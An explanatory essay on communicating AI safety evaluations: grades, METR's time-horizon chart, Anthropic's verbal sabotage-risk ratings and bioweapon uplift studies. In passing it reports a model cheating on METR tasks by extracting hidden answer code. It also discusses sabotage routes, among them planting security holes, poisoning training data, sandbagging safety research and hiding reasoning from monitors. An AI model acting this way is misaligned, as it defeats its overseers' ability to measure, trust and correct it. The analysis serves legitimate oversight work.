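In another prominent use of grades, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gives whole companies letter grades for safety. One input is a set of benchmark scores with a maximum of 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.93 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 0.90. The gap was wider on system and operational risks, where GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Claude 0.81, but Claude was slightly ahead on societal risks. A deployer can't infer these differences from a company's letter grade, which also reflects much besides benchmark scores.

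Other evaluators publish numbers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines five evaluations and rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. AILuminate's score counts only unsafe responses, so a chatbot that refused everything would do very well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate for each model and test and states its unit. For chemical weapons, the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. To turn those rates into AILuminate grades, somebody would have to choose a reference. Gemini 4 Neon would be "Poor" if the reference were GPT-6.2 Astra, but "Good" if it were a rate of 6%.

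The best argument for grades is that most buyers won't study a rate, and that a rate from an unreliable evaluator looks more exact than it is. A coarse grade is a reasonable way to rule out the worst products. AILuminate gave "Poor" to OLMo, an older model that MLCommons had included because its makers had done less to make it safe. It gave Mistral Large "Fair" without output moderation and "Good" with it, which helps a deployer decide whether to turn moderation on.

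Grades are much less useful for choosing among products that have already passed. Eight of the 15 systems were graded "Good", and one product in that band can have almost three times the unsafe-response rate of another. A deployer choosing among those eight needs the rates for the hazards that matter to its users. MLCommons' own *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* advises against relying solely on the benchmark.

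## One number and a chart: METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reports its best-known result in hours, which seem to need less explanation than a grade or a failure rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, and the chart has reached well beyond researchers. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from Senator Bernie Sanders and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

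The horizon measures what a model can do, not whether it does anything harmful. It matters to safety because some dangers, such as a model automating AI research or copying itself and continuing to run outside human control, require long stretches of technical work. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it used the horizon as part of its case that the model added little risk of either kind. Anthropic reaches a threshold in its safety policy when AI makes capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

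### From task results to hours

The suite METR used until recently, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts for each task. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. The model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

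METR next fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where METR chooses *h* and *β* to match the model's results as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

In December 2025, METR estimated that *h* was 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five, at 27 minutes. Together, these figures imply a *β* of about 0.58, which gives a success rate of about 71% on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. The success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 4 hours 49 minutes.

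A model can also be much more reliable on some tasks near its 50% horizon than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A deployer whose work resembled the first third would find GPT-5 much more dependable than "50%" suggests.

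### The missing interval

The full estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by randomly redrawing its tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. The upper bound was high mainly because the suite had too few long tasks to rule out high values. METR said at the time that it would be surprised if the true horizon exceeded 20 hours. In January 2026, one of the researchers behind the chart wrote in a note for METR that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

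Many people repeated the estimate without the interval. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026) listed it as 4 hours 49 minutes, which looks precise to the minute. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, rounded it to "about five hours", which looks more like an approximation. For the next model, Opus 4.6, she gave the estimate of about 12 hours with its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and warned against taking the number literally. The newsletter Understanding AI found that interval by hovering over the model's dot on METR's website. Many people saw the chart as a screenshot, which loses whatever appears on hovering.

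The interval for Opus 4.5 later narrowed a good deal. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, taken from METR's data file in October. The upper limit was now about four times the lower one, down from 11 times. The headline figure moved by only a few minutes, so anyone following it alone would have missed most of what METR had learned.

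Some writers may leave out a range for fear that readers will trust the number less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this concern in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, they showed people figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the statement used words rather than a numerical range. However, the ranges were for familiar kinds of statistics and were much narrower than "between two hours and twenty". A range that wide might reduce trust in METR more, perhaps justifiably.

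Decision makers may not use a range even when they have one. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants estimated a programme's effect, saw results from an evaluation and then revised their estimates. They gave too little weight to the confidence intervals, a bias Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. They also responded more to good news than to bad.

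Suppose an official expected Opus 4.5 to have a time horizon of two hours and was 95% sure that it was between one and four. By a rough calculation using Bayes' rule on a logarithmic scale, METR's original estimate should have led her to raise hers to about 2.5 hours. The later estimate had nearly the same headline figure but a narrower interval, and should have led her to about 3.2 hours. If she neglected variance, she would reach the same answer both times, and would probably raise her estimate too far after the first.

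The first of these two studies weakens one excuse for leaving out the interval. The second suggests that putting it back wouldn't be enough for many policymakers. A sentence explaining what difference the interval makes might help them more, for example that the data can't distinguish this model from one with half its horizon.

### "How long AI systems could work on their own"

The hours in METR's time horizon measure how long tasks take people, but readers most often mistake them for how long a model can work on its own. Zero Shot Press introduced METR's project as a way to measure "how long AI systems could work on their own". The first question in METR's own FAQ is whether the horizon means this, and METR answers no. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a five-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person five hours in well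 under an hour, or fail at it just as quickly.

The difference is considerable for an official deciding how often a person must check on an AI agent. If an agent with a five-hour horizon works five times as fast as a person, it could get through a task that takes a person five hours in one hour, with an even chance of failure. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can safely run unattended for five hours.

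Better error bars would not correct this misreading, because it comes from the name and the unit. A "time horizon" of "5 hours" sounds like how long the model can work. "Solves half of the five-hour tasks" would be clumsier but harder to misunderstand, though it should also specify that these are software tasks.

METR's January note lists several other mistakes, including the assumption that the horizon applies to all work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon on such tasks would be three to seven minutes. The research group Epoch AI points out that a similar calculation based on chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days.

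Readers also treat the hours as a measure of which jobs AI can do. METR likens its tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge could do, and it writes them so that a program can check the answers. Most jobs, however, involve other people and goals that nobody has fully specified. Epoch AI points out that people still write their own emails, even though most take less than an hour, partly because the model doesn't know what they discussed with a colleague last week.

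Other accounts obscure the success rate. Poleg's redrawn chart in *The Task Horizon* correctly states that it uses a 50% success rate, but then describes the chart as showing the work that models can complete "reliably". Few people would call something that fails half the time reliable. METR's note says that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. Taken literally, the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 puts its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but METR has far too few tasks to measure a horizon at that success rate.

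In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. Sydney Von Arx of METR told its reporter that people were "reading too much into the graph". In the same article, the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji questioned whether a task that takes longer is necessarily harder. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) described optimists citing the chart as evidence that human-level AI was close, and people worried about safety citing it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Neither conclusion follows from success rates on software tasks, although the trend may reasonably affect how likely someone thinks either outcome is.

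### Critics of the chart and the defence of the trend

Some critics think the measurements are too poor to be worth interpreting. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart "cannot be saved". He objects most strongly to the completion times recorded for humans. METR's original study had about three successful attempts per task, many by people recruited through its employees' professional networks. METR paid these recruits by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than such recruits. Witkin also notes that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which more closely resemble real work.

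He is also right that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about the human times. METR fixed those times before calculating the intervals, so the intervals reflect uncertainty about the choice of tasks.

METR replies that the trend matters more than any single value. If the human times are all too long by the same factor, so are the horizons, and the doubling time doesn't change. With horizons doubling every four months, even a tenfold error would shift the dates by only about 13 months (log₂ 10 is 3.3 doublings). Someone planning for a capability that might arrive in the next few years could tolerate that shift.

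Witkin answers that the errors are probably not uniform. Specialists might save little time on a two-minute task and a great deal on a ten-hour one. If a task's true length grew only as the 0.8 power of its measured length, a four-month doubling time would become five months. METR (2026) acknowledged when it released the larger suite that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The timing data are therefore sparsest for the longest tasks, where this error would matter most. The critique *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about the original suite, which had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025.

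In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested part of this dispute by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide individual horizons by 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

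That supports METR on the main point, but the estimated trend has also changed. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubles every seven months, or grows about threefold per year. The newest reported doubling time is 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth per year. Some of that change is probably real acceleration, but METR has also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite. A policymaker who hears only that growth is "exponential" could assume either rate.

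### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

METR usually draws the chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. This is useful because on an ordinary axis GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes would be one seventy-second the height of Opus 4.5's, and most earlier models would lie along the bottom. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth when they extend it by intuition, as Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*.

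But many people can't read logarithmic axes. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, showed Americans the same death counts on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. About 84% of those who saw the linear axis answered a basic question about the graph correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The choice of axis also affected how worried people were and which policies they preferred. A legislator looking at METR's chart could easily think the straight line means that models gain the same number of minutes each year.

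The axis also changes how uncertainty looks. The original interval for Opus 4.5 extended three hours below the estimate and more than 15 hours above it. On an ordinary axis, the upper arm of the error bar would be about five times as long as the lower one, but on METR's axis it is one and a half times as long.

Even a reader who understands the axis may assume that each tenfold rise represents the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by reanalysing METR's data, estimating how hard each task was for AI models and comparing that with how long it took people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps are the same height on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the horizons alongside plots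 of task difficulty for models against the time people take.

Even scientists misread error bars. In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues asked 473 published researchers to move two averages apart until the difference was just statistically significant. Many placed them wrongly, and many failed to consider whether the two averages came from the same participants. METR's models all attempt the same tasks, so their errors are correlated, and comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the overlap of their error bars suggests. A careful reader who saw the intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap might therefore dismiss the difference too quickly. METR still advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

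### Estimates beyond the end of the suite

By early 2026 the best models were solving many of the longest tasks, and the estimates became much more sensitive to METR's choices. In a March review of its methods, METR (2026) described correcting a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. The review also showed that a model's horizon can fall when the model improves, which is awkward to explain to a legislator. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

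In May, METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated unusually often, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Model and method | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
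| Opus 4.6, standard method | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Opus 4.6, unpublished tasks only | 7.2 hours | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A journalist could have truthfully reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11 hours or of more than 270 hours. METR published both figures and a third, and said that none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The time horizon was meant to inform that judgment but played little part in it, because METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

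METR's newest results came out on 20 November in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), whose title covers both the fast progress in skills useful for AI research and the growing difficulty of measuring them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

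Some coverage kept this second half. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and he added in the rest of the headline that AI "still fails the judgment test". The headline omitted the success rate and the range, as did most mentions of Opus 4.5.

The main dispute now is over the gap between checkable tasks and ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam's extrapolation for September gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177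 times Google's. That would put the internal figures at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam obtained the 26.7 hours by converting scores on a different index into METR's units, so the comparison is stronger evidence against extending the chart than against METR's measurements. But people often extend the chart, and METR did so itself in its original announcement, where it predicted that AI agents would handle tasks of days or weeks within a decade. A firm deciding how much work to hand over learns more from a 12-minute horizon on its own kind of task than from a 27-hour horizon on a different kind.

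## Words for probability in AI risk reports

METR calculates its time horizon by fitting a curve to success rates. Anthropic had no success rates to use when it had to state how likely one of its models was to help cause a catastrophe through its own actions, so it described the risk in words rather than numbers. In a pilot report finalised in October, Anthropic (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of this kind. It has since used variations of that phrase for newer models, and outside reviewers have had to decide whether they agree.

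### The argument behind the phrase

The pilot report is about sabotage, meaning actions that a model takes on its own and against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on three claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or its actions on such tasks, even when told to. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. A model like that would probably fail visibly at an elaborate plot, so fairly modest monitoring would be enough.

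This argument is weaker for simple actions that a model needs to take only once. Anthropic therefore also assessed nine routes to catastrophe, such as planting security holes in code or poisoning the training data of later models. For each route, it judged how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex the actions would be, and rated the factors working against that route as strong, moderate or weak. It thought leaks of confidential information were the least well controlled, because leaking takes little skill, but also the furthest removed from catastrophic harm.

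"Very low" summarizes all these judgments, most of which were also expressed in words. Anthropic explained that it did not understand the routes well enough to agree on a precise probability, but it did use numbers for some of the parts. For example, it thought that deliberately poor work by Opus 4 on safety research was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for an experiment or safeguard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, changed "triple" to "quadruple" for Opus 4.6 and downgraded Anthropic's limited dependence on AI for this research from a moderate protection to a weak one.

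The overall rating for sabotage was still "very low but not negligible". That may have been right, since Anthropic had also improved its monitoring. But anyone who compared only the two ratings would have missed that part of the argument had weakened.

### The wording in 2026

| Report | Risk | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
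| February 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | Automated research | "Very low" |
| February 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |
| April 2026 | Overall risk from Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
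| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | "Low" |

Anthropic's February summary gives no percentage for any of its four ratings. The chapter on sabotage comes closest to giving a number when it describes the size of the harm. Anthropic was worried about actions that would cause "a very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and a footnote gives the example of a 50% proportional increase. Like "12 times more likely", this is a relative risk that leaves out the baseline. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a 50% increase through sabotage. The model then adds 1 in 2,000 to the chance of catastrophe if that chance is otherwise 10%, or 1 in 20,000 if it is otherwise 1%, and Anthropic could call either addition "very low".

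The April wording, for a much more capable model, gives the direction of the change but not its size. It would fit a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Anthropic also changed its statement about the future. It originally wrote that it needed to speed up its work to keep risks low and had "an achievable path" to doing so. In the revised version, it claimed such a path only to "significant improvement" on the alignment failures it had already identified in Mythos Preview. The risk rating was the same in both versions, but the revised one is considerably less reassuring.

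In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's argument still implied a very low risk, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Both explanations could be right, since the incidents could have caused the uncertainty. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the ratings had worsened but neither was above "low".

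Raising a risk rating because of uncertainty may look like a confusion of likelihood with confidence, but it can be correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an argument for a tiny risk may itself be wrong. If *A* means that the argument is sound and *X* is the catastrophe, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose the risk is 0.1% if an argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. With 99% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 0.15%. With 90% confidence, it is about 0.6%, four times as high, even though the 0.1% estimate hasn't changed. A reader can't tell from the word "low" which of these quantities changed.

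### What METR agreed to

METR agreed with the pilot report's conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It called the risk from Opus 4 "low" in the summary and "very low" later in the review. METR probably meant nothing by the difference, but ten months later Anthropic's move from one of these phrases to the other was news.

METR agreed but also raised objections. It thought Opus 4 might have learned to act on misaligned goals without writing any reasoning about them, in which case monitors that read the reasoning would miss them. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model's awareness of being tested had not distorted the results. These objections slightly lowered METR's confidence but did not change its conclusion, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

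METR (2026) again accepted a risk rating of "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6, but called several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's full *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticized Anthropic for not estimating, even roughly, how often a model would have to misbehave before this counted as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such an estimate, it is hard to say what finding would have changed Anthropic's rating.

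The disagreement was sharper over the risk that automated research could advance science and technology faster than governments and companies can cope with. METR (2026) agreed in May that this risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low", but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate to establish it. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Much of that evidence came from a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. They judged whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that no participant thought so. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five people had first chosen a higher answer. When Anthropic followed up,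 four chose the lowest answer, and the fifth never answered the question directly.

Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answers as fifteen who each thought it was 45%. The risk of catastrophe could still be far below 45%, since a model that can do a junior researcher's job need not cause a catastrophe. But because the survey couldn't distinguish these two groups, it gives little support to the phrase "very low". METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review but did not, which is some evidence that the process allows criticism.

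### "A serious possibility"

Intelligence analysts had the same problem in 1951, when an American estimate judged that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce the estimate at the Central Intelligence Agency, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at about 65/35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20/80 to 80/20.

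The colleagues had therefore agreed on a phrase but not on the probability it expressed. Kent proposed a short list of terms with numbers attached. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 percentage points. Some of his colleagues resisted, and he called them poets and people like himself mathematicians.

A 2015 directive, ICD 203, gives American intelligence agencies an official scale for probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has its own.

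| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

American intelligence analysts call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", while climate scientists call it only "unlikely". The IPCC's probability ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is "likely" too.

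The IPCC and ICD 203 both treat confidence separately from likelihood. The IPCC bases its confidence levels on the strength of the evidence and how much experts agree. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. Anthropic's "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" combines them in roughly the way that rule is meant to prevent.

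Anthropic could not use the ICD 203 or IPCC scale unchanged. The ICD 203 band for "very unlikely" includes 10%, but hardly anyone would call a 10% chance of contributing to a catastrophe "very low". The IPCC's lowest band includes both 1 in 200 and 1 in a million. A scale for catastrophes would need most of its steps below 1%, where these two have almost none.

### What readers make of the words

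Even official definitions don't ensure that readers interpret the terms correctly. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Their answers differed considerably from the official ranges, even when they could consult the table of definitions. People's views on climate change also affected their answers.

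Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the exercise with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*. Readers generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" to mean well below 90%, the intended minimum, and "very unlikely" to mean well above 10%, the intended maximum. Printing the range beside the term, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", brought their answers closer to the official bands and helped them tell the terms apart, though many answers still fell outside the bands. The pattern was similar across languages.

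If people read Anthropic's wording in the same way, they will take "very low" to mean a higher probability than Anthropic intends. Nobody can check this, because Anthropic has not published what range of probabilities it means by the phrase.

A more serious outcome may raise readers' estimates further. In *Communicating Environmental Risks* (2011), Harris and Corner found that people give a higher number for the same probability word when it describes a more severe event. One explanation is that readers assume a speaker wouldn't mention a remote chance unless it was worth mentioning, and they infer this more strongly when the outcome is frightening than when it is trivial.

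Probability words, unlike numbers, also direct attention towards an event or away from it. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, told people either that there was "some possibility" that a migraine treatment would help or that this was "quite uncertain". People assigned the two phrases similar probabilities, but those who read the first were much more likely to recommend the treatment. Choosing between such phrases is close to equivalence framing, such as choosing between "98% refused" and "2% answered".

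When a report calls a risk "very low but not negligible", the first part of the phrase implies that a legislator can probably turn to something else, and the second part implies that she shouldn't. A writer who shortens the phrase has to choose which implication to keep. METR dropped "not negligible" from its conclusion about the pilot report, while NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quoted the whole phrase under a headline about the most alarming findings.

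### How the International AI Safety Report handles uncertainty

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment, but it lacks a table of percentage bands like the IPCC's. It mostly expresses uncertainty in ordinary prose, describing the evidence, noting where it is thin and explaining what experts disagree about. On jobs, for example, it reports that some economists expect new work to make up for losses to automation, while others expect lower employment and wages.

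The report judges that current AI systems lack the abilities needed to escape human control, and states that experts differ widely on how likely future systems are to do so. The 2025 edition was more specific: some experts considered it implausible, some likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be so great.

This is more candid about disagreement than a single agreed phrase. If Kent's colleagues had described their views this way, the State Department would have learned that some of them expected an attack and others didn't. But "some" could mean two experts or half the field, and two experts may use "modest" and "likely" for the same probability. Asking each contributor for the probability of a defined event by a stated date would show how much of the disagreement is real, and where people who seem to agree have quite different numbers in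 mind.

### Would numbers be false precision?

People usually object to numerical probabilities because nobody has observed a set of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. A figure such as 0.3% would be a guess that looked like a measurement. Journalists would repeat it without the caveats, as many did with METR's "4 hours 49 minutes". Anthropic's staff might also be unable to agree on a figure, and an average would hide their disagreement.

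These are good reasons not to publish a single figure to one decimal place, but weaker reasons to publish only words. Anthropic decided that the risk was low enough to go on developing and deploying its models, so it must have ruled out some probabilities as too high. "Very low" rests on the same guesswork as a number, but doesn't tell a reader which probabilities Anthropic ruled out. A range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" would convey the uncertainty and still exclude 5%. If the staff disagreed, Anthropic could publish the spread of their answers.

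There is also some evidence that numbers based on judgment contain information that words lose. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts of geopolitical events, for which the forecasters had no simple frequencies either. Rounding the forecasts to match verbal categories, including those recommended to American intelligence analysts, made them less accurate.

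That result doesn't carry over fully to AI catastrophes. The geopolitical questions had answers soon enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes and for researchers to score the forecasts. Nobody will be able to score an estimate that Opus 4 had a 0.1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Even the absence of any catastrophe would hardly distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

Numbers can also have drawbacks for the people who produce them. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments with national security professionals. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information, contrary to what critics of numbers had feared. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident.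 An evaluator could reasonably conclude that wide ranges are safer than point estimates.

### Very low over what period?

A probability is hard to use without a time period. Anthropic's headline conclusion about Opus 4 refers to the model's deployment but gives no time period. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years under several possible meanings of "very low", assuming that the risk stays constant and that each period is independent.

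| Meaning of "very low" | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.1% |
| 1% a decade | 1% |
| 1% a year | 9.6% |
| 1% in each six-month reporting period | 18% |
| 10% a year (the top of the IPCC's "very unlikely") | 65% |

The middle three rows all use the figure 1%. Someone who heard "a 1% risk" without the time period could misjudge the risk by a factor of 18, and someone who heard only "very low" could misjudge it by far more.

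The severity of the harm matters as much as its probability. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people means ten expected deaths, and a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills ten million means 100,000. Anthropic limits its claim to catastrophic outcomes, but "contribute significantly" to such an outcome could cover anything from a decisive act of sabotage to a leak that makes a later disaster slightly more likely. According to thezvi, Anthropic defined risk in August as total expected harm, which combines likelihood with severity. Under that definition, "low" isn't a probability, though readers could easily mistake it for one and translate it into a percentage.

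A policymaker also needs to know which developers' systems a risk estimate covers. In February, Anthropic distinguished the risk its own systems add from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It rated sabotage as "very low but not negligible" on both counts, although the two are different quantities. If each of five developers independently posed a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 39%, compared with 9.6% for one developer alone.

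## Inconclusive results: tests of help with biological weapons

Anthropic had no measurements from which to calculate the risk of sabotage, but researchers have run experiments on another possible catastrophe, in which a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon. In a typical uplift study, one group uses the internet, another uses the internet and a model, and experts score what each group produces. These studies are expensive, so most are small, and several found a difference that could be due to chance. A writer can truthfully present such a result as reassurance ("no significant uplift") or as a warning ("we could not rule it out").

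### RAND and OpenAI in early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an experiment for RAND, an American think tank, in which twelve teams of three played attackers and each wrote a plan over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed AI models from summer 2023. Experts in biology and security rated the plans from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if that figure is below 5%.

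Mouton and colleagues accurately reported "no statistically significant difference" between the plans. They also concluded that attack planning "currently lies beyond" language models' "capability frontier", although they had not measured how far beyond. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes a broader conclusion from RAND's January 2024 publication, that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". Walsh thought this might overstate the result, since the teams had only written plans.

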